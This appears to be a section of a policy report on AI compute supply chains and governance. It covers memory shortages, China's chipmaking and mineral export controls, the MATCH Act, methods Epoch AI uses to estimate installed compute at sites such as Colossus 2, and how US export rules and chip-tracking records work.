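Memory is the stage with the clearest evidence of shortage. In October 2026 SK Hynix forecast that demand would exceed supply through 2030, and it had already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 production capacity under long-term agreements (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). In a July interview, its CEO, Kwak, had predicted that 2027 would be the tightest year and that demand would exceed the company's capacity beyond 2030 (杨, *SK海力士CEO：2027年将迎来史上最严重存储芯片短缺，供不应求或持续至2030年后*). By August he expected supply and demand to be better balanced after 2030.

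Market researchers report the same shortage as SK Hynix, which benefits when customers fear a shortage because they sign longer contracts at higher prices. Revenue from DRAM, the working memory from which HBM is made, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Counterpoint attributes the growth mainly to prices, since shipments rose only about 4% from the previous quarter. It expects supply to stay tight because the main new factories will not start production until 2028.

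TrendForce, another research firm, expects contract prices for DRAM including HBM to rise by a further 15% to 20% in the fourth quarter of 2026. It expects a slower rise than in the third quarter because contracts with price ceilings cover about half of purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*).

The case for a shortage into 2028 is therefore fairly strong. The last two years of SK Hynix's forecast are much less certain, because they depend on AI spending continuing to outgrow the factories the industry is now building. Memory makers have often overbuilt in good years and then seen prices collapse. Kwak expects customised products to soften the next downturn, but he has a commercial interest in saying so.

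Ordinary memory is also in short supply, partly because of AI. Counterpoint reports that data centres used to install one ordinary processor for every four GPUs and now install one for every two. Each ordinary processor in a Vera Rubin rack has up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as the previous generation. HBM revenue nearly doubled, but its share of DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew faster. Memory makers may have less reason to switch capacity to HBM, although IT之家 reports that HBM prices are catching up.

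An assessment team can use the HBM shortage to estimate the maximum number of AI chips produced. A Rubin unit uses eight HBM stacks, so a million stacks are enough for at most 125,000 units, however many processors TSMC makes. To make this estimate, the team must know how many stacks went to Nvidia and how many to other designers. The estimate also doesn't show how much output would rise if memory became plentiful, because TSMC's wafer or packaging capacity might limit output at only a slightly higher level.

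### China's separate chain

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, so Chinese companies have had to build a supply chain without them. Huawei designs Ascend AI processors, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes them with DUV machines. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Some of these machines make advanced chips, while others make the older designs that China produces in much larger volumes, including about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips for cars and household electronics.

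Industry insiders put the yield from SMIC's approach at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%. Under the formula above, that gap implies about four times as many defects if the chips are the same size. An analyst at the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese factories cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

These figures do not establish how many Ascend chips SMIC made in 2026. A team would have to estimate output as

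usable chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield.

If each wafer holds 60 large processors, 1,000 wafers would give 24,000 usable chips at a 40% yield and 48,000 at 80%. SMIC does not publish how many wafers it reserves for Huawei, and the 40% yield is an estimate from insiders. If a team knew the number of wafers only to within a factor of two, and placed the yield between 30% and 50%, its highest estimate would be more than three times its lowest. The team would also have to adjust for performance, since an Ascend chip made with older tools provides less compute than a Rubin.

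Sales are easier to estimate. The OECD cites a 2025 estimate that gave Huawei 28% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators and Nvidia 54%. Huawei's share can rise without growth in its output if rules on finished chips keep Nvidia out of the market.

Memory could also limit the Chinese chain. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) had 9% of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Counterpoint expects that share to fall as South Korean firms begin supplying HBM4, which suggests that it does not expect CXMT to offer a comparable product soon.

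Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) has grown faster, but it makes flash memory, which stores files and cannot replace HBM. IT之家's *Counterpoint：长江存储 NAND 闪存比特出货量位居第三，同比增长约 50%* (2026) reports that Counterpoint ranked YMTC third in the world by volume, with a 16% share. Its third factory, about as large as its existing ones, should open in 2027. Treating CXMT and YMTC alike as "Chinese memory" would lead a team to overestimate how close China is to supplying its own AI chips.

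### The American proposal on chipmaking equipment

In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, to close the gap between American export rules and those of the Netherlands and Japan. The bill combines a ban on certain equipment with restrictions on certain companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. It would bar anyone from exporting DUV immersion lithography machines to anywhere in China. An earlier version also banned cryogenic etching tools, but an amendment removed that ban.

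The MATCH Act's company restrictions originally applied to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, and to their subsidiaries and affiliates. Suppliers would need a licence to sell them equipment or spare parts or to repair machines they already own, and officials would normally refuse it. Several of these companies are already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, but officials can currently grant exceptions. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which describes the bill after a House committee passed it, lists only SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips.

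Repairs may matter more than new sales, because Chinese factories already have hundreds of DUV machines that need regular maintenance. American toolmakers cannot legally service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Banning new sales but allowing repairs would leave SMIC's existing production largely intact.

Washington would first try to persuade its allies to adopt matching rules. The Senate text allows 150 days after enactment for this, plus up to 90 more in some circumstances (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the deadline would fall in late May 2027, or in late August with the full extension. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would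 have to apply American rules to equipment from foreign manufacturers.

The Dutch government is lobbying against the bill. ASML expects China to account for about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's chief financial officer argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of rival machines. Some evidence supports this. Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, while controls were tightening, according to Bernstein estimates in the Hindustan Times.

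That share covers all chipmaking tools, though, and Chinese suppliers are weakest in lithography. Tom's Hardware reports that China has no domestic DUV immersion machine suitable for mass production, and that nobody has confirmed that its leading candidate is being used in production. A ban could therefore hold back SMIC for some years even if it made Chinese suppliers stronger later. It would also stop Chinese factories from expanding production of older chips for cars and appliances, and of older memory, while memory prices are already climbing.

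By early December the bill was close to passing. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Negotiators had softened the rules on repairs, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than being banned outright. The effect of these rules would depend on how often officials gave permission.

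### China's controls on minerals

China has its own controls at the other end of the supply chain. It produced 99% of the world's raw gallium and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also leads in germanium, though the agency gives no share. In 2024, China mined 60% of the world's rare earths used in magnets and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

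A Rubin processor consists mostly of silicon, so it does not depend on germanium, gallium and rare earths the way it depends on photoresist. Germanium goes into the fibre-optic cables in data-centre networks, gallium nitride into high-voltage electronics, and rare-earth magnets into precision motors. Cutting off these materials would therefore affect the equipment around the processor sooner than the processor itself.

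China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its controls on chip technology, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. The ban caused shortages, and some American companies brought in supplies through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). A ban on exports to one country does not fully cut off its supply if other countries can buy the materials and resell them. Evertiq does not report how much these indirect imports cost.

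China added controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff dispute. In October it extended the controls to more materials, as well as to industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. *Chained to China* (2025), a chapter by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, describes such controls as a tool for extracting concessions in trade talks. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times credits them with helping to make Washington back down in 2025.

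Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce in South Korea in October 2025, and China suspended several of the measures the following month. Twelve months later it extended the suspensions, but only briefly:

| Measure | Began | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
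| Ban on supplying these materials to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Controls on seven rare earths | April 2025 | Probably in force |
| Wider rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

It is unclear whether the suspension covered the April 2025 controls, because accounts differ. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) can be read as saying that China paused both sets of rare-earth rules. Bloomberg describes a pause on additional controls, which suggests that the original ones continued.

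The suspensions have not restored normal trade. Chinese exports of rare earths to the United States in the first half of 2026 were about 20% below their 2022–2024 average, according to customs data in *Торгова війна на паузі* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet 24tv.ua. American officials complain that China has not kept its promises on minerals. Slow processing of license applications can reduce shipments without a ban, but lower demand or earlier stockpiling could also explain part of the fall.

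Each side can therefore hurt the other, but over different periods. China can slow mineral exports within weeks by delaying licences, but its customers can then draw on stocks, recycle scrap or buy through third countries. A ban on DUV machines and repairs would take effect more gradually, as machines wore out, and take much longer to overcome. The minerals truce will expire first. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research group, as saying that the latest extension runs for only two months.

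### Telling large suppliers from irreplaceable ones

The University of Virginia series tries to distinguish suppliers that are merely large from those that are hard to replace, for 18 materials used in microelectronics. It uses United Nations trade records to map countries as points in a network and exports as arrows between them. The first paper measured how concentrated each material's exports were. The NSDPI paper of May 2025 simulated the loss of the best-connected countries. For many materials, removing the top 10% was enough to break the network into separate pieces.

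That simulation still doesn't separate a country's size from how easily it can be replaced. A country may have many trading partners because its prices are low or because they have always bought from it, and they might switch easily. The NSDPI paper of July 2025 therefore looks for countries whose removal would greatly reduce the value of global trade in these materials and whose pattern of exports is unusual. Software ranks the countries on both criteria, and analysts then look for substitutes for those at the top.

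Suppose two countries each export 40% of some material. One sells the same grades to the same kinds of customers as five smaller exporters, which could increase their exports if it stopped. The other sells a grade that no other country exports. Market share would rank the two equally, while the Virginia method would rank the second higher.

The method picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. The series' first paper suggests likely reasons why: Congo leads in mining cobalt and tantalum, Turkey has the largest known deposits of boron, the United States has Spruce Pine, and Japan dominates photoresist. The researchers admit, however, that the method gives too little weight to China. This is a serious failure because the method is meant to find irreplaceable suppliers, and China has a 99% share of raw gallium.

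Limits in the trade data may explain part of this. Customs codes group gallium with several other metals, so the total hides China's dominance of gallium. Export figures also leave out whatever China refines and uses at home. And a country that restricts its exports will look less important in the next year's figures, even as its customers learn how much they relied on it.

The NSDPI paper of June 2025 applies a related ranking to particular buyers, using trade data from 2017 to 2024. It finds the United States especially exposed to processed-material suppliers in China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the European Union. China depends less on foreign suppliers overall but relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand.

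A team could ask the same two questions about companies, but it could not answer them from trade records. ASML's control over the supply chain depends partly on the engineers who maintain its machines, and TSMC's depends partly on what it has learned about defects. To judge whether a rival could take over, the team would need evidence from the factories, such as how long Nvidia takes to approve memory from a second supplier.

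## Counting installed computing power and finding who holds it

A developer can use chips from earlier years as well as new ones, so an assessment team needs to estimate both yearly factory output and the installed base, meaning the AI chips already delivered and usable. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that uses company accounts, customs records and satellite images.

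### From one chip to a campus

Even a count of chips can be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 is a module with two B200 GPUs, and its NVL72 rack holds 36 modules, or 72 GPUs. A company that announces 50,000 GB200s could therefore mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database says that people usually mean the smaller number.

Operators link racks into a cluster that can work on one task, and a campus may have clusters in several buildings. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they are close together, usually within 10 km, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if no network links them. A campus's total computing power can therefore exceed the amount it could use for a single training run.

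To add up different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match their speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit speed of each ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second).

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's data sheets often list a doubled speed that depends on a shortcut for skipping zeros, which most work cannot use. An analyst has to halve that speed before converting it to H100e.

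The unit doesn't count memory or the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a model answers users. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

Many of the chips sold are also not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, only about 16 million of those were running. The gap is this large mostly because fast growth keeps much of the stock new.

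### Three ways to estimate the total

The first method uses sales: an analyst divides a chip designer's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then allocates the chips among buyers. Nvidia rarely names its customers, but for most of 2025 it said that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners combines such statements with analysts' estimates for each company and checks the result against capital spending. For example, analysts had estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's spending, which seemed unlikely when Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13%.

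Sales figures cover small buyers as well as large ones, but they don't show where the chips end up. Nvidia records revenue when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and the chips may not run until months later. Smuggled chips are a particular problem, and Epoch did not add an estimate of those in China until April 2026.

Epoch AI's corrections give an idea of how large the errors can be. In March 2026, it lowered its estimate for Trainium2, an Amazon chip, from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to its *Changelog* for chip sales. It had inferred the higher number from one large Amazon project and based the lower one on Amazon's own disclosures. In April, it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, inflating the world total by about 5%, according to its *Changelog* for chip owners.

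The second method starts from buildings. Large AI data centres have rows of cooling units, backup generators and a substation, all of which satellites can photograph. Local permits often list the generators or the floor plans. Epoch estimates the cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, and uses it to work out the IT power, meaning the power that servers and network equipment can draw. The number of chips is then

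chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × overhead),

where the overhead covers the other parts of the servers and the network. For a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit.

Estimates for most sites are less clear-cut. Epoch's analysis suggests that four in five estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building. For a building at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first got 1.5 GW, far too much for its size, because it had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

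The bigger weakness is undiscovered sites. Epoch's database covered 46% of the world's working AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Data centres below 100 MW are easy to miss, and standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans when seen from above. Coverage is also best in the United States. This may be why *AI Data Center Compute Capacity, U.S. Versus The Rest Of The World* (2026), by the investment firm GSFM, gives the country 93% of global AI compute, far more than the customs records below suggest.

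Owners' statements are the third source. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its compute as electrical power over several years. It reported about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Such figures can be very good, but companies choose what to publish and nobody audits it. Companies also announce plans without confirming the results. Meta said in January 2024 that it would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100-class GPUs by the end of that year, but it has not confirmed whether it reached that number.

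A team should be careful when the three methods agree, because they share data. For example, Epoch uses the buildings of Elon Musk's AI company to estimate how many chips the company owns, but it often uses its own records of chip purchases to guess which chips a building contains. An error in one database can therefore reappear in the other and look like confirmation.

### The 2025 baseline and what it left out

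The main reference for earlier years is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues. They collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, including each system's chips, power, cost, owner and country. The performance of the largest systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware cost doubled every year. Companies' share of total performance rose, while that of governments and universities fell. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. If the trends continued, the leading system in 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW.

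Those national shares come from a dataset that Epoch now maintains. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* reports that the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's cluster performance. The shares are right only if the researchers found about the same proportion of each country's capacity. If they found 20% of American capacity, 10% of Chinese capacity and 15% of everyone else's, the true American share would be about 63% and the Chinese share about 25%. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who use Epoch's data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leave China out of their chart of planned clusters.

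The growth trends have held up better. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing power every seven. At that pace of power growth, a site would reach 9 GW around the middle of 2029. IT power at the record sites is growing about 2.3-fold a year and computing power about 3.3-fold. Computing power per watt is therefore rising about 1.4-fold a year, so a team that tracked only electricity would underestimate the growth in computing power.

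### Colossus and Colossus 2

The leading system in the 2025 dataset was Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee. It belonged to xAI, Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI. Colossus had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW per chip. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its successor at 946 MW, which at the same power per chip would run about 630,000 chips of the same kind.

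But Epoch thinks Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips. Nvidia rates a B200 in a large rack at about 1.2 kW, compared with 0.7 kW for an H100. With Epoch's overhead factor of 1.74, each B200 takes about 2.1 kW of IT power, so 946 MW would supply about 450,000 of them. If they were all B300s, at 1.4 kW each, it would supply about 390,000. The site would have fewer chips than in the first calculation but far more compute, which Epoch estimates at 1.1 million H100e, or about 2.5 for each B200.

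The calculation also depends on reading Epoch's 946 MW as IT power, which excludes cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply. Epoch usually assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the largest cloud providers) and 1.4 times for others, so Colossus 2 could need about 1,320 MW in total. Someone who mistook 946 MW for total power would divide it by 1.4 and get a much lower chip count.

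| How a team reads the 946 MW | Estimated chips |
|---|---|
| IT power, 1.5 kW per chip as at the first Colossus | 630,000 |
| IT power, all B200s | 450,000 |
| IT power, all B300s | 390,000 |
| Total power, all B200s | 320,000 |

The starting ratio has the same ambiguity. If the first site's 300 MW was total power, each chip used only about 1.1 kW of IT power, and 946 MW would supply about 880,000 chips. This reading is less likely, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power for that site, after some newer chips were added.

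Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, puts Colossus 2 at roughly 550,000 GPUs of the newer types. That many would need at least 1,150 MW of IT power, so if Epoch's figure is right, some of them were not running yet.

Different designs also get very different amounts of computing from the same electricity, as Epoch's estimates for six sites show:

| Site | IT power | Compute | Power per H100e |
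|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e | 0.83 kW |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 1.23 kW |
| Huawei Horinger, China | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 2.10 kW |

New Carlisle had the most power of any site Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 but ranked third in compute. Epoch's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site that uses Huawei's Ascend chips and needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same compute. A team that applied the ratio of compute to power at American sites to Chinese power data would greatly overstate China's compute.

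### Location, owner, operator and user

At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips, the developer Crusoe built and runs the site, and OpenAI uses it.

| Site | Location | Chip owner | Operator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | Crusoe | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |

The location, owner, operator and user of chips each matter to a government for a different reason. The government where the chips are located can send inspectors or order the power cut. The owner can sell the chips or rent them out. The operator knows who enters the building and how much electricity it draws. Only the user decides what to compute, and the user can change without any chips moving. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus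 1, which had until then belonged to a competitor's research programme. Satellite images would not show that change.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, three-quarters of it in its own TPUs. The remainder is harder to divide among owners, but it includes Chinese companies and neoclouds, which are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had 850 MW of active data-centre capacity.

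OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in a list of owners, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud provider. They rank first and third among the five developers in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates what each had available for research, training and serving customers in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
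|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first. DeepMind's is especially wide because Google also uses its chips for search and advertising, rents many of them out, and doesn't publish how it divides them.

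The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million then working, so these five developers were not using most of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest could switch to training at short notice, so a team that counted only the developers' current capacity would underestimate how much compute the developers could rent.

The best figures for countries come from customs records. Epoch used them, together with data on domestic production, to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's current share at 5%, but it is part of a fictional scenario about the continent's future and no substitute for a proper count.

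China's share depends on whether the team counts compute by location or by use. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad. If so, they use 1.25 times as much compute as is located in China, and a 10% share by location would be about 12.5% by use.

The absolute amount is less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the computing that Chinese models would need. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100e. The agreement is encouraging because the authors compared results only at the end, but they claim accuracy only to within an order of magnitude. Rented compute and smuggling are the main unknowns on the supply side.

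### Electricity and money

In Epoch's model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. A team can use these figures to check whether claimed spending is consistent with claimed power.

American companies' spending matches the scale of the growth in sites. Goldman Sachs projected that the five hyperscalers would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with about $102 billion for China's largest technology companies (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). This $764 billion would pay for about 20 GW of IT power if all of it went into complete AI data centres. The true figure is probably lower, since Amazon's total includes warehouses and all five companies buy ordinary servers. Oracle, by contrast, leases its buildings and spends nearly everything on computing equipment.

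Chinese spending is harder to convert into computing power because Huawei's chips differ from American ones in both price and performance. The spending ratio of about seven to one is therefore not a reliable estimate of the ratio in computing power.

Financing could limit the growth of computing power before chip supply does. In June, Epoch projected that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would have to borrow more or draw on savings. But in an August study of Anthropic's plans, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to leading developers getting more compute.

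Power can be a more immediate limit, because a large site may be ready before the local grid can supply it. SpaceXAI got around this at Colossus 2 by installing gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. Cleanview found that the site received no power from a utility, so a team relying on utility records would have missed one of the world's largest AI data centres. Colossus 1 gets 300 MW from the grid and nearly 200 MW from turbines.

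Utility records, where they exist, show the energy a site has used, which is less than it could use. Epoch estimates that average consumption is 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site with an average draw of 700 MW could therefore have a total capacity of about 875 to 1,170 MW.

### Campuses in the Gulf, Europe and Asia

Many of the largest overseas projects are still mostly plans. In May 2025 OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi on a campus planned for 5 GW, with the first 200 MW due in 2026. The same month, a group including the Emirati fund MGX and the French developer Mistral announced a campus near Paris planned for 1.4 GW. Counting such planned capacity as installed would badly overstate the total. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists deployed chips, chips being installed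 and announced chips in separate columns, and a government could do the same.

DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, had 473 MW of IT power in November 2026, the fifth most of any site Epoch tracked. DayOne runs another data centre nearby, and Alibaba's cloud business has six in the country. *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), from the Brazilian outlet iG, attributes the country's data-centre growth to cheap electricity, good undersea cables and Chinese demand for American chips. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that three-quarters of the foreign data-centre capacity that Chinese companies use remotely is in Southeast Asia. A count by location would credit that capacity to Malaysia and its neighbours.

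iG also reports that investors have put about $559 billion into Malaysian AI infrastructure since February 2025. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for 14.7 GW, almost as much as the 15.1 GW at all 96 sites in Epoch's November list, most of which are American. The figure is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps in the currency or the period it covers.

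## Following AI chips across borders

Nvidia's processors usually reach a foreign data centre through several other companies. For a site in Malaysia, a Taiwanese server maker such as Gigabyte may build the processors into servers, a distributor in Singapore may take the order, and the data centre's operator pays. A team can check public estimates of who owns computing power by following individual shipments through the paperwork.

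### The records a sale leaves

| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Exporter and licensing government | Approved buyer, chip model and maximum quantity | Whether the exporter shipped anything |
| Invoice | Seller and buyer | Model, quantity, price and date | Anyone beyond the immediate buyer |
| Customs entry | Customs offices at both ends | Value, weight, origin and destination | Usually the chip model, because AI servers share codes with other computers |
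| End-user statement | Seller, sometimes the licensing government | Who the buyer says will use the chips, and where | Whether the statement is true |
| Warranty and repair file | Chip or server maker | Serial numbers and the place of repair | Equipment that never needs support |

None of these records covers the whole route, so the team has to match them. Suppose a licence allows 10,000 GPUs, and the server maker invoices a distributor for 1,200 servers with eight GPUs each, or 9,600 GPUs. Customs records show 1,200 servers arriving, and the end-user statement lists a single data centre. If an inspector counts only 1,000 servers there, 1,600 GPUs are unaccounted for. Some may be in storage or away for repair, and the operator may have lawfully sold others. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, but the team can use it to decide which documents to ask for next.

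Bloomberg recently reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, although US policy bars those chips from China. Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's records could establish the first sale, but reporters had to find out where the servers went afterwards. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its GPUs, which suggests that he cannot get this information from his own government's records.

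### When a chip needs an American licence

US export rules can apply to an Nvidia chip that never enters the United States, because they cover foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. An exporter has to check the chip's performance, its destination, the buyer and the intended use. A fast chip bound for Britain may not need a licence, but a slow one may if the buyer is on the Entity List or plans to use it for weapons.

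The Commerce Department, which issues the licences, scores each chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation.

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

In October 2022, the department began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China that computed as fast as the originals but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese developers could buy them legally for about a year.

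A second rule, in October 2023, dropped the data-exchange test. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some slower chips with a lot of performance for their size, so that designers couldn't avoid the rule by replacing one fast chip with several small ones. The rule also covered companies based in China wherever they operated. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just low enough to avoid the new limits. But the H20 had fast memory, which often matters more than raw speed when a model is answering users.

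The Trump administration blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). David Feith, a former National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, described these events to the Senate Banking Committee.

The Biden administration had meanwhile tried to limit chip sales worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left close allies largely free to buy chips, kept the ban on China and similar countries, and capped sales to most others. Without special approval, buyers in a capped country could together import at most the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs, according to The FPS Review. That cap is small by current standards, since DayOne's campus in Johor could power about 225,000 B200s, which provide as much compute as roughly 560,000 H100s, or eleven times the cap.

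The Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not formally replace it. Feith thinks this accidentally opened a gap, because the Biden administration had folded the older limits on Chinese companies abroad into the new rule. For about a year, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers with Blackwell chips that its parent could not buy in China. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that such sales need a licence. In November it added licence requirements for chips going to certain foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers.

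The Entity List has a similar weakness, because it names companies and a listed company may own others that are not listed. The Commerce Department briefly adopted an Affiliates Rule in 2025 that extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. According to Feith, the administration shelved it after Beijing threatened retaliation. An assessment team therefore has to look up a buyer's owners as well as its name. Feith also complained in June that additions to the list in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. The department did add seven Southeast Asian companies on 23 November, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore.

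### H200 approvals and deliveries

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, with more and faster memory. The following month, the Commerce Department said it would consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls within both limits, while Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 36,000 to 40,000, well above the limit. The department also capped each chip's sales to China at half of its sales to American customers.

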